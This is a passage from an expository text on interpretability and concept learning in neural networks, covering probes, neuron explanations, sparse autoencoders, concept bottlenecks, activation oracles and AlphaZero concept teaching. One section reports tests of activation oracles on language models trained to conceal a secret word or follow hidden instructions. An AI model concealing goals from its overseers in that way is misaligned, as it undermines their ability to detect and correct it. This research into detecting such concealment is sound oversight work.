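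For some rules, even this model had learned to handle particular alterations without learning the rule that covers them all. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training and then tested on it, the model stayed above 90% for all ten rules if the new alteration was an instruction inserted in the text, but for only six if it was extra spaces and three if it was text formatting.

Testing cannot rule out every alternative rule. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model may seem to follow "contains the word 'lizard'" but actually follow "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would think to try "zyrpluk". They count a rule as faithful if it predicts the model's answers across a wide range of strings. A model could meet this standard by comparing strings with the examples instead of applying the rule, and finding that out would require looking inside the network.

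The prompt that asked for the rule also contained labelled examples, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from them as any outside reader would, without access to how it had produced its own labels. Success would then show skill at concept learning rather than self-knowledge.

Two later studies put the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained language models on many separate examples, such as the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and then asked for its definition. The models were unreliable, especially the smaller ones, but they could sometimes give the definition even though no single training example contained it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to choose the riskier of two options. The models then described themselves as willing to take risks, although the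 training data never mentioned this trait.

Results like these are better evidence that a model can report what its own training taught it. But "I take risks" is much vaguer than a classification rule. It describes both a model that always takes the larger gamble and one that does so only when the possible prize exceeds some amount. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to offer the model risky choices with small prizes.

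## Recovering concepts from inside trained networks

To find out whether a model applies its stated rule or compares inputs with examples, an investigator has to look at the model's internal activity, the numbers its units compute while it processes an input. A network may produce thousands of these numbers for a single word or picture, and none is labeled.

Many methods for naming the concepts inside a trained network are themselves a form of concept learning. A researcher gathers inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it, records the network's activity on each, and looks for a pattern in the activity that separates the two groups. The result depends on which examples the researcher gathers and which kinds of rule the method considers.

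### From example pictures to a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept from a network's activity. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used probes to test which concepts affect an image classifier's predictions. To study "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things as positive examples and random photos as negative ones, runs them through the network, and records the activity of one layer. The probe, a linear classifier, learns a weight for each unit in that layer, adds up the weighted activity, and classifies a photo as striped if the total is above a cut-off.

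The probe's weights define a direction, and moving the layer's activity in that direction makes the probe more confident that the picture is striped. Kim and colleagues call this list of weights a concept activation vector. The analyst can find it without retraining the network, and in one case 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough.

The next step is to find out whether stripes affect the network's answer "zebra". The method imagines pushing the activity a tiny distance along the concept vector and calculates whether the network's zebra score would rise or fall. For a picture x, the sensitivity is

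S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) is the layer's activity, h is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a zebra score, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The term ∇h(f(x)) lists how fast the score changes as each unit's activity increases. The dot means multiplying matching entries of ∇h(f(x)) and v and adding the results.

Suppose the layer has only two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the rates of change for one zebra photo are 2 and −1, then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and moving the layer's activity toward stripes would raise the zebra score. If the rates for another photo are 1 and −1, then S = −0.2, and the same move would lower the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S is positive. It doesn't depend on the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photo scores 1.

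Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

They also ran a test in which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they measured how well each network did on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results.

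Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, did much worse. Fifty online workers looked at such maps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Finding a concept that the network ignores

Suppose a network has learned to pick out red objects in the eight-object world. One of its layers has three units, which record colour, shape and size, and the output depends only on the colour unit. A probe trained on that layer to detect "round" will be right about all eight objects, although shape doesn't affect the output. A probe's high accuracy therefore shows that the layer's activity contains the information it was trained to detect, but not that the network uses it.

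Sensitivity is meant to solve this problem. Changing the shape unit has no effect on the output, so if the vector for "round" involves only that unit, its sensitivity is zero. But if most of the round examples are red and most of the others are blue, the probe may put some weight on the colour unit too. The probe's vector then has a positive sensitivity, and the analyst wrongly concludes that roundness matters. Retraining the probe 500 times against new random pictures may not reveal the mistake, because the positive examples stay the same.

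Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* that even an accurate probe does not show how to change the network's activity so that only the probed concept changes. Without a way to do this, it is hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the layer may represent the concept in a form the probe cannot learn. A linear probe cannot learn an exclusive or, so it will miss a concept that a layer represents as "unit 1 or unit 2 is active, but not both". A more powerful probe would find it, but it might also find "red or round, but not both" in a layer that represents only colour and shape, because the probe could combine the two itself.

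### Writing a neuron as a formula

An analyst can also start from a single unit, or neuron, and search for the concept that describes it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with logical formulas. For an image network, they marked the 0.5% of pixels where the neuron was most active. These marks are the labels, and the attributes are 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "blue", that people had already outlined in the same pictures. The search looks for the formula whose pixels best match the neuron's. Its measure is intersection over union (IoU):

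IoU = pixels marked by both the formula and the neuron / pixels marked by at least one of them.

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two share nothing. Suppose a neuron in the eight-object world is active for the two red round objects and the large red square:

| Formula | Objects it includes | Shared with the neuron | Included by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
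| red and round | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| round or large | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| red and (round or large) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these by one concept using "and", "or" or "and not", keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. Keeping several formulas helps because, in the table, a search that kept only the best one would begin with "red" and miss the perfect three-literal formula, which it can reach only from "round" or "large". Keeping ten can also miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes a search that is guaranteed to find it, much as CORELS does for rule lists.

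One neuron's formula was "(water or river) and not blue". When the search allowed only single concepts, it labeled another neuron "bullring", with an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten.

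That is still a poor match, though the measure accounts for some of the shortfall. If water covers 5% of all pixels, a neuron limited to marking 0.5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.1, even if every pixel it marks is water. Adding "and not blue" could raise such a score just by making the formula cover less. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activity, and extend the method to several ranges of activity.

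The available attributes also limit the formulas. One neuron's formula was "cradle or bus or fire escape", but Mu and Andreas think the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. They read the formulas of 128 neurons and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while the rest included unrelated things.

To test whether the network relies on these neurons, the researchers changed inputs by hand. One neuron that favoured the answer "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". The researchers also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". Given that three women are preparing a meal, the network correctly accepted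 "The ladies are cooking". When the researchers changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", it answered "contradiction", although the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking.

These cases do not show how often a formula predicts the effect of a change, because the researchers chose them. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises the method for not checking that its formulas reflect what the network does. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against treating a formula as proof that a neuron encodes a concept.

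A neuron that is easy to describe does not necessarily help a network make accurate predictions. The image network tended to be more accurate on inputs that activated neurons with high IoU (a correlation of 0.31), but in the sentence network the correlation was −0.60. Judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting a word, so a neuron that a short formula describes well is probably detecting a shortcut, like "has claws" for lions.

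### The same neuron on three kinds of text

Many researchers skip the formula and just read the inputs that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that this can be badly misleading. They ran more than 600,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT, a language model from 2018, and listed the top sentences for individual neurons. For neuron 221, the examples they give from three of the datasets look like this:

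| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| questions from the website Quora | they ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | they begin with a date and report an event |
| novels | somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who had read only the Quora list would have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. As a comparison, they included top sentences for random directions, arbitrary weighted mixtures of all the units that nobody had any reason to think meaningful:

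| Ten sentences chosen by | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| highest activity of one neuron | 80% |
| highest value along a random direction | 82% |
| chance | 14% |

A pattern in the sentences that most activate a neuron is not evidence that the neuron is special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along the same direction in another dataset are a different group of neighbours. The annotators contributed too, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per list as others.

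Some neurons did have a stable relation to a concept. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four datasets. Chance would produce about 1.7% in one dataset and far less in all four. A list of top sentences from one source is still a poor way to find these relations.

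### Labels written by language models

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to label. A sparse autoencoder tries to avoid this by rewriting the activity as a combination of a much larger number of features, few of which are active at once. One that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used had about 131,000 features, of which roughly 114 were active for any one word or piece of a word. Nobody could label so many by hand, so researchers have language models do it:

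1. A program runs a large body of text through the network and collects passages that activate the feature and passages that do not.
2. A language model reads both groups and writes a short description of what sets them apart.
3. A language model gets the description and new passages, without being told which of them activate the feature, and predicts which ones do.
4. The description's score is how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

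This is a simulation test like the ones Lage and colleagues gave people, with a language model as the reader. The score depends heavily on which passages the test includes. If the passages that do not activate the feature are random, even a vague description may score well. The description "furniture" would separate passages about living rooms from random text almost as well as "living rooms" does. Adding passages about dining rooms would distinguish the two descriptions.

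One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied had the description "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences containing "living room" from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the accuracy measure that Caruana and colleagues used for the pneumonia models, and guessing gives 0.5. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. Both "living rooms" and "the English words 'living room'" fit all the English passages, so a test in English alone could not have shown which description was right.

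Other descriptions were wrong. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Sometimes the description was reasonable but the feature had nothing to do with the task. A feature for full stops and other punctuation separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, because in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Reading the feature's description exposed this flaw in the data. But an ordinary probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation, so the researchers could have found the flaw without the autoencoder.

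### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If features match the concepts a network uses, they should make concepts easier to learn. A probe limited to 16 features has far fewer rules to choose from than one that can weight every unit freely. If one of those rules is right, the sample bound implies that fewer examples are enough. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising headlines from a newspaper's front page.

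They imagined a researcher who tries several ordinary methods on each task, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Then they asked whether the final test results improve if the researcher can also choose a probe built on autoencoder features:

| Condition | Effect of the feature-based probes |
|---|---|
| plenty of balanced data | chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks; average result slightly worse |
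| as few as two training examples | no meaningful improvement |
| one class much rarer than the other | no meaningful improvement |
| up to half of the labels wrong | no improvement over logistic regression |
| test examples of a new kind, such as another language | often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, the study compared a feature-based probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would not have been reliable for choosing the best method. It also tested eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, and the newer ones were not significantly better.

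An earlier report found feature-based probes slightly better than ordinary ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such a result. When the feature-based probes could use every word in a passage and the ordinary probes could use only the last, the feature-based probes won on 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use every word, their share fell to 8.7%.

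This is good evidence against using these autoencoders to build more accurate detectors, but it does not rule out using them to discover concepts. A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought of and collected examples for, while an autoencoder produces a list of features without being given any concepts. The list's value depends on how well its features are described, and some of the descriptions are wrong. The researchers also note that even the network's true concepts might give a probe only a small advantage.

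### Networks with named attributes in the middle

Designers can build concepts into a network instead of searching for them afterwards, in the spirit of Rudin's argument for models that are readable by design. Koh and colleagues trained networks with two stages, a design they call a concept bottleneck. The first stage predicts a list of named attributes from a picture, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, and the second predicts the answer from those attributes alone.

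They tried three ways of training one. An independent bottleneck trains the second stage on the true attributes. A sequential bottleneck trains it on the first stage's predictions. A joint bottleneck trains both stages at once, balancing errors on the attributes against errors on the answer. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 X-ray records using ten attributes, and the other was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photos using 112 attributes:

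| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade (scale 0–3) | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified, new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

For the last column, the researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network relied on the background more than the bottlenecks did.

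A bottleneck also lets a person correct an attribute and see the answer change. When the researchers replaced two of the ten predicted X-ray attributes with the recorded values, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset, not from doctors using the system, so they show what perfect corrections could achieve.

### What leaks through the bottleneck

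The leakage objection is that the second stage may receive more information than the attribute names convey. In sequential and joint bottlenecks, the first stage passes on a score for each attribute instead of a yes or no. Suppose it scores "red" at 0.9 for round red objects and 0.8 for square red ones. Both count as "yes", so the attribute is perfectly accurate, but the second stage can use the difference to work out the shape. A person who reads "red: yes" is missing part of what the decision depends on.

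One result in the 2020 paper looks like leakage. Koh and colleagues trained a joint bottleneck that gave little priority to the attributes, and its grades got slightly worse when they replaced its predicted attributes with the true ones. If the second stage relied only on the named attributes, the true values should have improved its grades.

There are several replies:

- **Train the second stage on true attributes.** An independent bottleneck never learns to read hidden information in the scores. It may be less accurate, as it was for birds, with 24.0% wrong against 19.9% for the joint version.
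- **Restrict the scores.** *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a part that predicts each internal score from its own attribute, which is a way to discourage scores from carrying anything else.
- **Let the extra information through openly.** Koh and colleagues discuss a second path that goes straight from the picture to the answer. Correcting one attribute then no longer has a clean effect, because the other path may carry the same information.

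None of these replies guarantees that an attribute means what its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the predicted attributes back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. This could happen with the bird data because Koh and colleagues gave all the birds of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise a crow by its outline and report black wings without looking at the wings. The bottlenecks got about 3% of attributes wrong on ordinary photos and about 7% when the backgrounds changed, so their attribute predictions may have depended partly on the background.

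Bottlenecks also need someone to label the attributes of the training pictures. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models that match pictures with text have removed this requirement, because they can score how well a picture fits a phrase such as "hooked beak". The reader then has to trust another network's scores. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes that programs can also learn logical rules over the attributes in a bottleneck. Such a rule would be as readable as a rule list, but its reliability would depend on how accurately the attributes were detected.

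### Asking one model about another's activity

A newer approach trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. The question contains placeholders, and at each placeholder the method adds recorded activity from the studied model to the copy's own activity. If h is the copy's activity at a placeholder and v is the recorded activity, the new value is

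h + |h| × v/|v|,

where |h| is the length of h. The recorded activity is therefore always as strong as the copy's own, whichever layer it came from.

The copy then trains on about a million questions with known answers. Some come from seven existing yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Others are about the instructions a model had received or the words just before or after the recorded activity. A probe learns one concept from its examples, while an activation oracle learns to answer questions about many, including some not in its training.

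The researchers tested oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had never trained on activity from these models, and the word did not appear in the text they were processing. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, on models following hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. On three of four such tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only question the model.

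Because the researchers knew the secrets, these results are good evidence that an oracle can extract real information. But when an oracle is right only 21% of the time, a user who does not know the secret cannot tell which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from developers that their oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low". It also describes a 2026 test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. A user can ask several times and keep only answers that mostly agree, which filters out random guesses but not a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

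Oracles can also miss a concept that is present in the activity, so an oracle that never mentions a concept is weak evidence that the studied model does not represent it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what the activity represents from what the oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that further training has left with blind spots for particular concepts. The method is still developing. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on activity from a single layer, halfway through the model, while the recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses every layer of a model with 27 billion weights.

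### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these methods look for concepts that people already have words for, but a network that outperforms people may also use concepts that they lack. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its activity. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use other concepts, or hold the same ones in a form that the test could not detect.

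In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have. Nobody could label examples of an unknown concept, so they took the labels from AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before each move. Positions along the continuation it selects are positive examples, and positions along a worse one are negative examples.

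The method then looks for a concept vector v that scores the preferred continuation higher at every step. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations for the two positions at the same step, v · z⁺ should be greater than v · z⁻. Many vectors satisfy this condition, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, and most of its entries tend to be zero. This preference is the method's inductive bias, and it plays the same role as a preference for short formulas.

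Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, and trained it on some of those positions. If it did not improve on the others, they dropped the concept. This removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then kept only the vectors they could rebuild better from the activity in AlphaZero's games than from the activity in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

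Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on 13 of the remaining concepts, each studying three or four different ones. They first solved puzzles based on those concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
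| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| all | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The gain is probably not just chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the standard error of 0.12 reported by Schut and colleagues suggests. That figure would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. Whole-number changes with the same average and the same number of rises, ties and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

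The study also had no comparison group. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less that way, but they did not repeat this test with people. The grandmasters may have improved because the first puzzles taught them to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less easily influenced.

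The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a rule. The researchers say the concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying. They describe one as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. In one puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

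Michie's ultra-strong level requires a program to state what it has learned as well as teach it, but here the concept was taught without being stated. The grandmasters may have learned the concept in the vector, or a broader habit such as looking for quiet moves that go against general principles. Either would have raised their scores, because every puzzle came from a position where AlphaZero's unusual plan was right. Finding out which they learned would require similar-looking puzzles where the natural move is best.
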